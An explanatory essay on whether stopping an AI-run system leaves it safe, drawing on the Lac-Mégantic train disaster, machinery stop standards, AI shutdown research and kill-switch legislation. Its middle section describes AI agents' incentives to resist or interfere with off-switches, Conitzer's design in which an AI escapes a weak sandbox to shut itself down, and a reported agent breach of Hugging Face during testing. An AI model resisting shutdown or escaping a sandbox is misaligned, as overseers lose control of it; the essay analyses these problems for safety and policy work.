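# Does halting an AI-run system leave it in a safe state?

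## What a safe state is, and why stopping may not reach one

An AI-run system is a physical process, service or software task in which an AI makes the moment-to-moment decisions. Laws and proposals for governing such systems often include some form of off-switch. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a "halt in a safe state". The legal scholar Perez observes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the requirement leaves open what counts as a safe state. This matters because a stopped system may still hold heat, pressure, weight on a slope or half-finished work, and other equipment may have to keep running to prevent harm. The danger can therefore remain even if the AI obeys the stop command at once.

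Engineers in older industries faced this problem long before AI ran any systems. A 2013 railway accident in Quebec is a simple example.

### The train at Nantes

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway freight train stopped for the night at Nantes, on a main track that sloped down towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. It weighed about 10,290 tons and carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. A single engineer was in charge of it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* sets out the night's events, which investigators reconstructed almost to the second from the lead locomotive's data recorder.

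The train had three kinds of brake. The automatic brakes act on every car. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and when the pressure in it drops, a valve on each car uses air from the car's own reservoir to press the brake shoes against the wheels. The independent brakes act only on the locomotives. Compressed air from the locomotive presses their shoes on directly, so these brakes hold only while the air lasts. Hand brakes are mechanical and need no air.

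The engineer stopped the train with the automatic brakes, set the independent brakes, tightened the hand brakes on seven vehicles and shut down four of the five locomotives. The engineer then released the automatic brakes to test the hand brakes, but left the independent brakes on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. Investigators calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place and that the hand brakes supplied about 48,600, too little to hold it alone. The independent brakes more than made up the difference, as long as the lead locomotive's engine drove the air compressor.

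That engine was in bad condition and smoking heavily. The engineer and a rail traffic controller agreed to leave it until morning. At 23:40 somebody reported a fire on the train to the emergency services. Firefighters pulled the emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine at 23:58 and put out the fire. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. A track foreman came to look, the traffic controller received a report, and everyone left.

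With no compressor running, air leaked out through the brake system's many connections. Seven minutes after the shutdown, the pressure in the brake pipe started to fall by about one pound per square inch (psi) each minute. Eight minutes later, the pressure in the locomotives' brakes also began to fall, from 69 psi. At 00:58, just under an hour after the firefighters had stopped the engine, the locomotives' brakes were down to 27 psi. The independent brakes now supplied about 97,400 pounds of braking force. Combined with the force from the hand brakes, this was slightly less than was needed to hold the train, and it began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 01:15. Some six million litres of oil spilled and burned, and 47 people died.

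Several protections might have stopped the train. The automatic brakes come on when pipe pressure falls, but their valves respond to a pressure difference that a slow leak does not create. When investigators drained 80 psi from the pipe of a test car over 75 minutes, its brakes did not engage. The locomotive also had a vigilance device, which on most locomotives applies the brakes if the electrical power goes off. This one drew its power straight from the battery, so opening the breakers did not affect it. Two of the other locomotives had a system that restarts the engine when air pressure drops too far, but a manual shutdown disables it, and the engineer had shut both down manually.

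The locomotives had broken away from the cars in the derailment and stopped on an upward slope beyond the town. Nearly an hour and a half later, with no air left in their brakes, the leading group rolled backwards towards the fire and struck the group behind it.

No AI was involved in this accident, but it is relevant because each decision was ordinary. The railway's rules prohibited crews from relying on air brakes to hold a standing train, and they required staff to shut down a smoking engine. Both rules are sensible. That night, though, the train was being held by its air brakes in breach of the first rule, and following the second meant shutting down the engine that kept those brakes working. The people at the scene saw a stopped train with its fire out.

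### The vocabulary of stopping

A stop is any deliberate or automatic interruption of a running system, whether abrupt or gradual. A trip is an automatic protective stop that occurs when a measurement crosses a limit, as when a locomotive's vigilance device brakes the train because the driver has not responded in time. Engineers call a trip spurious if a faulty sensor caused it and there was no real danger. An emergency shutdown is a rapid, pre-planned sequence that takes a plant to a defined safe state. Someone must have worked out that state beforehand, which a stop alone does not require.

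The most widely applicable definition of a safe state comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on which many industries base their own safety rules. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the state of the "equipment under control" when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A note to this nearly circular definition adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate states between a hazardous condition and the final safe state, and that some equipment is safe only while it is continuously controlled, whether for a short time or indefinitely.

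So the standard does recognise safe states that depend on something continuing to run, and has done since at least the IEC's 1997 draft of the volume, which contains the same note. A second feature of the definition is even more relevant to AI, because it assigns the safe state to the equipment, which the standard treats as separate from its control system. Switching off a controller changes the control system, but whether the equipment is then safe depends on what the equipment does with nothing controlling it.

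A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when it loses power or control. The train's automatic brakes are fail-safe because a burst pipe applies them, whereas a burst pipe would release the independent brakes. A fail-operational system, which an aircraft's flight controls must be, keeps working after a fault because stopping would itself be dangerous. For driverless cars, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot finish its trip. The car needs some working steering and brakes to get there.

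The IEC has been wary of the term "fail-safe". In its 1997 draft, it said the concept may help when a system is fairly simple and its failure modes are well defined, but considered it inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard covers. The 2010 text softens this position by permitting fail-safe designs that meet the standard's other requirements. The accident at Nantes supports the earlier reasoning. The automatic brakes were fail-safe against a burst pipe but not a slow leak, and only someone who had thought of a slow leak could have known that. The failure modes of a controller built on machine learning are even harder to list. The IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

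### Three ways to stop a machine

The IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016) takes a more practical approach for factory machinery and sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

In a category 0 stop, the power goes off immediately, and a spinning motor coasts to rest or a mechanical brake stops it, as the drive manufacturer Lenze explains in *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*. The stop is uncontrolled. On a robot arm, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it slows down under control, which keeps the arm on its path, and loses power once it stands still. In a category 2 stop, the machine slows down in the same way but keeps its power afterwards, so the drive can go on monitoring and holding its position.

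When the controller is working, a category 1 stop, which is controlled, is usually better than a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. Universal Robots reserves the immediate power cut for cases where the arm has exceeded a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has developed a fault. Similarly, if people are halting an AI because they no longer trust its decisions, they can hardly rely on it to manage its own orderly stop, so some other component has to be able to do so.

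*Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, states that a category 2 stop may be used only for a change of operating mode, not in the event of danger. This is probably because the stop relies on power to hold the machine still, so the machine could move if the power failed. The train at Nantes was in a similar position, though the machinery standard does not apply to trains. A running engine was holding it still, and then the engine lost its fuel.

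All three categories rest on the assumption that a machine's dangerous energy comes from its power supply, which is true of most factory equipment. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, notes that today's safety systems therefore treat the unpowered state as the safe one, and that this is right for machines where removing power removes the danger. It adds that a hard stop can create further hazards, which designers must include in their risk analysis. Cutting the power does not remove the danger from gravity or from a chemical reaction that produces its own heat.

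### What "halting the AI" can mean

Because the controller and the equipment are separate, an order to halt an AI can have at least three different results, and people who discuss off-switches often don't make clear which one they mean.

The process may stop together with the AI, as the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Perez gives the escalator as the simplest case, because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is generally safe. Still, a sudden stop can injure riders. Perez places the escalator at one end of a range and AI agents, whose activity may be spread over many sites, at the other. Between them are process plants, which need to be shut down in sequence, and railways, where a stop in one place affects traffic in others.

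Alternatively, the process may continue with no controller. A furnace stays hot and a moving vehicle keeps moving. The stop command has turned the AI off as intended, but the situation may be worse than before, because the AI was also keeping temperatures and speeds within bounds. How much worse depends on the process, since some processes settle down when left alone and others drift towards a limit.

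The remaining possibility is that a simpler controller, a weaker model or a human crew takes over. The process continues, and the danger depends on how good the replacement is. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who only watch an automated plant lose the fine skills of controlling it and lack a current picture of what it is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the fault shows only when it is already beyond control. A human crew that replaces an AI may therefore take over when the process is hardest to control and they are most out of practice. A standby computer that has been reading the same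 sensors all along would presumably have a current picture, but it might not cope with conditions that the better controller could not handle.

### When automatic shutdown is an acceptable answer

Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution where shutting down a plant is "simple and low-cost", but that some processes must be stabilised instead, because of their complexity or cost, or for other reasons. An aircraft in the air is the example given.

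In the harder cases, the right response depends mostly on how much time there is. If the process can be left alone safely for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown is enough. If failures develop somewhat faster, highly practised responses can give operators more time, provided that they rehearse them often on a realistic simulator and that the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response needs more separate actions than a person can perform in the time, automatic equipment has to perform some of them. If a failure takes only seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

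That last step makes having an adequate response to failure a condition for building the system at all, whereas people often add an off-switch to a system they have already decided to run.

The weak point in Bainbridge's rule is the word "simple". Stopping the locomotive at Nantes was about as simple and cheap as a shutdown can be. It took one switch, and the fire went out. To give the right answer there, the rule has to cover the stopped condition as well as the act of stopping. Keeping the train stopped was neither simple nor cheap, because it required a working compressor or, going by the forces the investigators measured, roughly a dozen more hand brakes on the tank cars.

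### Three questions to ask of any stop

After a stop, safety may depend on keeping equipment working that nobody lists as safety equipment. The locomotive's engine, for example, was there to pull the train, but the brakes had come to depend on it.

A stopped state needs a figure for how long it will hold, and that figure can vary a great deal with the condition of the equipment. Starting from a full charge of air, the actual locomotives took an hour and six minutes to leak down to the pressure at which the train had rolled, while a similar train assembled by the investigators took an hour and 35 minutes. In an earlier runaway examined by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the air brakes held for about seven hours. Any of these periods would be long enough for people to conclude that the train was safe and leave.

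Restarting a stopped system carries its own risks. Bainbridge mentions that a plant may automate its normal running and its shutdown but leave start-up to people, so a stop can leave the operators with a task they seldom practise. Restarting can also undo whatever was keeping the system safe. On a train, the crew prepares to leave by pumping air back into the brake pipe, which also releases the automatic brakes on every car.

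## What AI shutdown proposals assume about the moment after the stop

Railway and machinery engineers ask what condition the equipment will be in once it has stopped. Research on shutting down AI began instead with the worry that an AI might resist. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards, so researchers set out to design one that would let people stop it. Most of their papers assume that nothing more needs to be done after a successful shutdown, and few describe the state that follows. Later laws and bills largely make the same assumption, although some contain a clause about the damage a stop can do.

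### Making an agent indifferent to its off-switch

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a goal that would make an AI "shut down safely if a shutdown button is pressed", without giving it a reason to block the button or to press it. They used two utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes), one for the AI's normal task and one for shutting down. The AI acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again under whichever function applies. The shutdown function has to specify what "safely" means, and the paper's mathematics works the same way whatever that function contains.

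An AI that expects a higher score from either shutting down or continuing has a reason to steer towards that outcome. One proposed solution adds a correction to the shutdown score. Let p be the probability that somebody presses the shutdown button, N the score the AI expects if nobody does, and S the score it expects from shutting down. The correction is N − S, so the expected total is (1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N. This total doesn't depend on p, so the AI gains nothing by interfering with the button.

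Because p and S have both dropped out of the algebra, the AI chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button. If the most productive way to run a plant would leave it dangerous when the AI suddenly stopped, the AI will run it that way however likely a stop is. Similarly, it would park a train on a slope with the engine holding the brakes if that saved a few minutes. Designers could prevent this by making it part of the AI's normal task to keep the plant in a condition that people can safely leave, but they would first have to work out what that condition is. Soares and his co-authors did not think they had solved the shutdown problem, partly because an indifferent AI has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the systems it builds.

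Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong came closer to describing a stopped state in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. When the agent is doing something harmful, a human operator presses a red button to "lead the agent into a safer situation". In their formal model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choices with those of a policy set by the operator, rather than turning the agent off. That policy could in principle bring a process to rest in the right order, more like an emergency shutdown than a power cut. However, the paper does not specify the policy, and its main example is an easy case in which a warehouse robot fetches boxes from outside, and when it rains a person shuts it down and carries it indoors.

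"Safely" in the title "Safely Interruptible Agents" refers to learning. A robot that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it outdoors may learn to stay inside or to disable its stop button. A safely interruptible agent ends up behaving as if it had learned the task without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, already has this property and that Sarsa, another algorithm, has it after a small change. But like the indifferent AI, the agent has no reason to work in a way that makes it easier to stop, so the robot will keep going out in the rain even if being halted there ruins the boxes it is carrying.

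Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, published in 2025, describes the agent that designers want: it shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents which meet some modest-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even at a loss to themselves. Perez points out that patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere. The argument covers only the agent's own losses from interfering, and leaves out losses to other people after the button has worked.

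A December 2025 paper by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon does address what happens after a shutdown. They prove that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that an AI must never disobey a shutdown command. If the designers set a penalty of a million points for disobeying, a task worth two million outweighs it, and a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty. They propose ranking options by obedience first and using task rewards only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. According to Perez, they attach the condition that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

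The condition is especially important for this design because an agent that puts obedience above everything will stop even in the middle of a dangerous manoeuvre, while one that weighs obedience against other things might finish the manoeuvre first. Whether stopping midway does harm depends entirely on the equipment around the agent.

### The off-switch game when being off has a cost

*The Off-Switch Game*, published in 2017 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, assigns the stopped state a value of 0. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to allow the action or switch the robot off.

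A rational human allows the robot's action only when its value to the human, U, is above 0, the value of switching the robot off. Waiting for the human's decision so yields the larger of U and 0, which averages E[max(U, 0)] over the robot's uncertainty. If the robot doesn't wait, it can get at most max(E[U], 0), which is never larger. A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave the off-switch working. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain, or if the human makes mistakes.

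This example is not from the paper. Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that being off has value −c instead of 0. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action. If the action is bad, the human either allows it and loses 20 or switches the robot off and loses c, whichever loss is smaller. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 0.2 × min(20, c), so the switch adds 4 − 0.2 × min(20, c).

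| Cost of being off (c) | Value of waiting if the human takes c into account | Added by the switch | Value of waiting if the human ignores c | Added by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

When being off does no harm, the switch doubles the value of the arrangement. When the harm is 15, the switch adds little, and at 20 or more it adds nothing, because a well-informed human would let even the bad action go ahead. The right-hand columns show what happens if the human believes that being off is always harmless and presses the switch whenever the action is bad. In that case, having the switch is worse than not having it once the harm exceeds 20.

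None of this refutes the original result. A utility scale has no natural zero, so "off" can be set to zero as long as everything else is measured from there. With c at 25, the two action values become +35 and +5 on that scale, and the game correctly implies that the human should never press the switch. But the zero doesn't show that nothing bad happens when the robot is off.

A single number also can't show how the harm from a stop changes over time. At Nantes, leaving the locomotive's engine off did no visible harm for an hour and then killed 47 people. The game further assumes that the human knows the value of each outcome better than the robot does. When an AI has been running a plant for months, the people at the switch may know less than the AI does about what will happen after a stop.

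### A shutdown that does "no harm"

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. The AI pursues its secondary goal, useful work, because it can't reach the primary one. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. The off-switch is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but deliberately keep the inner one weak, so that any ability they would find worrying gives the AI a way out. If they worry about unrestricted access to the web, for instance, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the AI about the page. A weak AI stays inside and works, while one that is too capable gets out and shuts itself down without doing the work, an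 outcome Conitzer describes as "no harm done".

Conitzer calls this first version of the argument "anything but watertight". Most of the worries that follow are about harm the AI might do while it is still running. It might destroy much else along with itself, start up other AIs to make sure it has really stopped, or delay the shutdown while it rearranges the world to guarantee success. Conitzer therefore wants the shutdown to be graceful and quick.

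Conitzer later considers the harm a shutdown could cause if a very powerful AI fails to get out for a long time and people come to depend on it, "possibly even existentially", before it works out how to shut itself down. Conitzer asks whether people could then go back to an earlier, less capable AI, and answers, "Perhaps, if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate". But the earlier AI could fail for the same reason. If the newer AI got out by using a widely publicised discovery, the older one might be able to use it too. Conitzer suggests choosing escape routes that an AI will find either immediately or never, so that any shutdown comes before people have begun to rely on it.

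This is the most detailed treatment of the stopped state in any of these papers, and its claim of "no harm done" covers only an AI that nobody yet needs. The paper's proof sketch has the same limit. It assumes that developers test AIs in order of increasing capability and finish evaluating each one before trying a stronger one, that the first AI capable of escaping presses the button at once, and that the developers then stop building stronger ones. On those assumptions, the shutdown happens during an evaluation. Perez points out that no engineer can guarantee the developers' restraint. Conitzer raises a related concern about restarting, which is that the failsafe was pointless if the developers strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on without first studying what happened.

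### Laws and bills on the damage a stop can do

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not define "safe state" but applies the term to the AI system, whereas the IEC's standard applies it to the equipment under control. On a literal reading, an AI that halts in an orderly way might therefore comply with Article 14 even if the furnace it was running keeps getting hotter. The provider has to build in the ability to stop and describe it in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. Perez notes that no public authority can order a running system into a safe state, and that no rule covers who may restart it or on what evidence.

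California's legislature went a little further in 2024 with *SB 1047*, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a large AI model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and all the derivatives they controlled. The bill would have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure" and to set out in advance the conditions for one. According to Perez, this was the first proposal to recognise that stopping can itself do harm. It did not specify how to reduce that harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

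The most developed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. In policy debates, a kill switch is a mechanism or legal power for shutting an AI system down quickly. The bill covers systems that take more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. It would require the companies behind them to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

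The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. These include a fallback for other people's operations that depend on the AI, which is to move them to "a backup system or an earlier version".

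The emergency power later in the bill has neither feature. After determining that a serious incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This standard leaves out the damage the order itself might do. For examples of what the Secretary may order, the bill refers to the actions that companies must be able to take, which don't include a handover to a backup. The company must notify users "to the extent practicable", with no minimum warning, so an operator whose plant runs on the model could learn of the order only when the model stops responding. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the Secretary takes up to five days to decide. The bill sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

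The penalties also encourage companies to stop fast. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty specifically for stopping in a way that does damage. The Secretary can act when, among other incidents, an AI's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A shutdown that did the same harm would probably not count, since the AI's conduct would not have caused it. Some of this is understandable, because an emergency order that waits for a study of its side effects may come too late. But the bill could require that study before an emergency arises.

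Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the next Congress begins in January.

The original version of Montana's Right to Compute Act, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required shutdown capabilities at critical infrastructure facilities controlled by an AI system. Whoever deployed the AI had to be able to disable its control of the infrastructure "and revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to the text quoted in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Few shutdown provisions specify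 so directly what should run the equipment after the stop. Bainbridge's work on automation suggests that a human crew may not be ready to take over, but a facility that had to show it could hand over control would at least have needed a crew.

Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The enacted section of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and to consider national and similar guidance in doing so. The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still describes the law as requiring shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure.

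Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's act, the older of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. None of the forty specifies the order of steps in a stop or when operation may resume, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

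Some of the texts do partly address what happens after a stop. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require providers to plan security for the end of a service, to tell users before it ends, and to keep records when a major security threat makes them stop. Microsoft's internal standard of 2022 asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every endpoint. A California bill that did not become law, the PAUSE Act, would have paused a companion chatbot after a user credibly expressed crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. It would also have barred the company from describing the pause to the user as a punishment, apparently out of concern for how a sudden silence might affect them.

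Perez wants legislation to go further. It should require emergency orders to limit disruption to other users, expire unless the agency shows again that they are necessary, and state the conditions for resuming. It should also require a binding plan, in place before deployment, that covers everyone whose cooperation would be needed to stop the system.

Policy advice has also started to address the damage that a shutdown can cause. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident. Blocking one network address affects fewer people than disconnecting many, and cutting off one chip affects fewer than cutting off a data centre. Broader interventions may do more collateral damage, although a serious incident may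 justify them. Officials also need to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how they will check that it worked. The paper links to recent kill-switch proposals, including a Senate bill, a House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order that Newsom issued on 18 September 2026, two years after the SB 1047 veto, to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

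The advice is sensible, but it is easy to confuse the least disruptive stop with the narrowest one. The firefighters at Nantes stopped a single engine, which was about as narrow an intervention as possible. To judge how disruptive a stop will be, officials need to know what depends on the component they are turning off, and the people who control the switch may not know that. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Those systems work because engineers have already decided what state each valve should be in when the plant stops.

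### What defenders of these proposals can reply

A straightforward defence of the technical papers is that they deliberately leave out the harm that stopping can cause. Careful preparation of a plant for shutdown is useless if the AI running it refuses to stop, so it makes sense to study separately whether an AI will obey and leave the stopped state to the people who know the equipment. Benavoli and his co-authors divide the work this way by making a safe transition a condition of their result. Conitzer's failsafe is likewise meant to supplement other safety measures.

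This defence of the papers is largely right, but the two problems are harder to separate than it suggests, because the indifference that makes an agent accept a stop also removes its reason to prepare for one. Dividing the work also requires someone to do the other half, and a law that demands an off-switch but leaves "safe state" undefined doesn't assign that job to anyone.

One could also reply that many stops will happen in testing, before anything depends on the AI. If developers halt a model during an evaluation, they lose some computing time and perhaps some results. The value of zero that the off-switch game assigns to shutdown is a fair approximation in such cases, and so is Conitzer's "no harm done".

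The kill-switch bill, however, excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that bring in at least $500 million a year. These are the systems that the most people are likely to depend on. Tests also don't always stay contained. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

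A defender can also argue that too few stops are a bigger problem than badly planned ones, and Perez has data that bear on this. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, he had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed before he applied them to the full set, and decided the hardest cases himself.

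After excluding 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies stopped it themselves in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cut-off inside the system, the kind of device that "kill switch" brings to mind. Among the 972 incidents without a stop, a way to stop the system was available but unused in 340 and possible but missing in 632. Every incident could, in principle, have been stopped.

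The figures have limits, most of which Perez sets out. A database of harms will miss many of the stops that worked quietly. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, so a shopping-centre robot that ran into a small child counts as unstopped even though the centre docked its robots within days. In the retained incidents, the two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system but only about 60% of the time on feasibility, before Perez resolved their disagreements. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and corrected five. Still, the main result is too lopsided for errors of this size to reverse it.

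It says less about systems that are risky to stop. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation, biased scoring and similar harms, where a halt leaves no hot furnace or moving vehicle behind. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, and doing so left no physical process running without a controller. Only 81 of the 1,213 incidents combined physical harm with a system that acted autonomously, and none of the three main questions asked whether a stop had done damage or would have. The data are good evidence that people should stop harmful AI systems more often, but they can't show how often a stop would make things worse.

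The two concerns also conflict less than the reply implies. In 340 of these incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. The coding doesn't show why, but people who are unsure what a stop will do have a reason to hesitate. In the worked example above, the switch added nothing when being off meant a loss of 25, and added 4 when being off meant no loss. Anything that reduces the harm of being off, such as a tested fallback or a restart plan, gives people more reason to use the switch.

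## How dangerous shutdowns and restarts are in refineries and chemical plants

CSET compared AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems used in oil refining and chemicals. Safety specialists in those industries often warn that half of all accidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other unusual operations, and that accidents are five times more common during startup than during normal running. If those figures applied to emergency stops, halting an AI-run plant as a precaution would increase the risk of an accident as well as cost money. The physical reasons for the danger are well understood, but the evidence for the figures is weaker than their wide use suggests, and few of the accidents behind them are known to have begun with an emergency stop.

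### Why changing state is hazardous

Engineers use the term "transient operation" for periods when a plant moves between running and idle, including startup, shutdown, standby and restart. When a plant has run steadily for months, it is in balance: as much liquid leaves each vessel as enters it, temperatures barely move, and the automatic controllers only have to correct small drifts. During a startup, the crew has to create that balance. *After Katrina* (2005), a bulletin from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), lists the flows, levels, temperatures and pressures they must stabilise in very large equipment. Many jobs go on at once, and many of the automatic systems are under manual control. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower overfilled it. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded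 and killed 15 people in and around nearby trailers.

Much of the work in a shutdown or restart is opening and closing valves by hand in the right order. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, describes a 2019 restart at the Phillips 66 Wood River refinery after planned maintenance. Operators opened the wrong valve and sent hydrocarbons into a heat exchanger that they should have bypassed. The pressure burst a flexible joint, and about 50,000 pounds of flammable material escaped in eight minutes and caught fire.

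Metal expands as it warms, and a thick flange warms more slowly than the thin pipe attached to it, so a joint that was tight at a steady temperature can open while the temperature is changing. In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, Jarvis and Goddard (2017), both risk engineers in the insurance industry, examined 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites that each cost more than $50 million. In 43 of these losses, a pipe, vessel or joint had failed, mostly through corrosion. Eight of those failures happened during startup, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that steady running had not revealed.

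Air and fuel can also mix and ignite. A furnace burns gas inside an enclosed box, and the flame uses up the gas as it arrives. If the flame goes out and a fuel valve leaks, gas collects until something ignites it. Jarvis and Goddard attribute a number of furnace losses to shutting off the fuel gas with manual valves, often without a formal checklist to keep the steps in order. In the refinery explosions at Torrance and Superior, air and hydrocarbons mixed inside units that were not running.

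Some materials keep reacting after a plant stops. A running process carries away the heat of the reaction through cooling, stirring or moving the material on, and a shutdown can end all three. The heat can then build up and cause a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction produces more heat. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, recommends teaching operators that temporary shutdowns and loss of cooling can both set off a runaway.

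Equipment can become dangerous weeks after it has been shut down. In 2002 a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after the company had shut it down, according to a later CSB safety digest. Staff believed they had isolated the column and considered it to be on standby. It still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, and steam leaking through closed manual valves kept heating the chemical until it decomposed. *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety, defines a shutdown as bringing a plant "to a safe and non-operating mode". The Pascagoula column did not stay safe, even though it was non-operating for all five weeks.

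Idle equipment can also change in ways that make the restart dangerous. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, a solid plugged a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, after a shutdown on 10 November 2014. Over the following days workers found the plug, warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to a waste gas vent. When the solid dissolved, liquid ran into the vent system and out through drains that workers had opened inside a building, killing four employees.

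A year earlier, at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, operators switched to a heat exchanger that had been on standby for 16 months while the rest of the plant kept running. Propane had got into the exchanger during that time, and the valves that would have let the propane out were closed. About three minutes after hot water began to flow through the exchanger, it exploded, killing two people and injuring 167.

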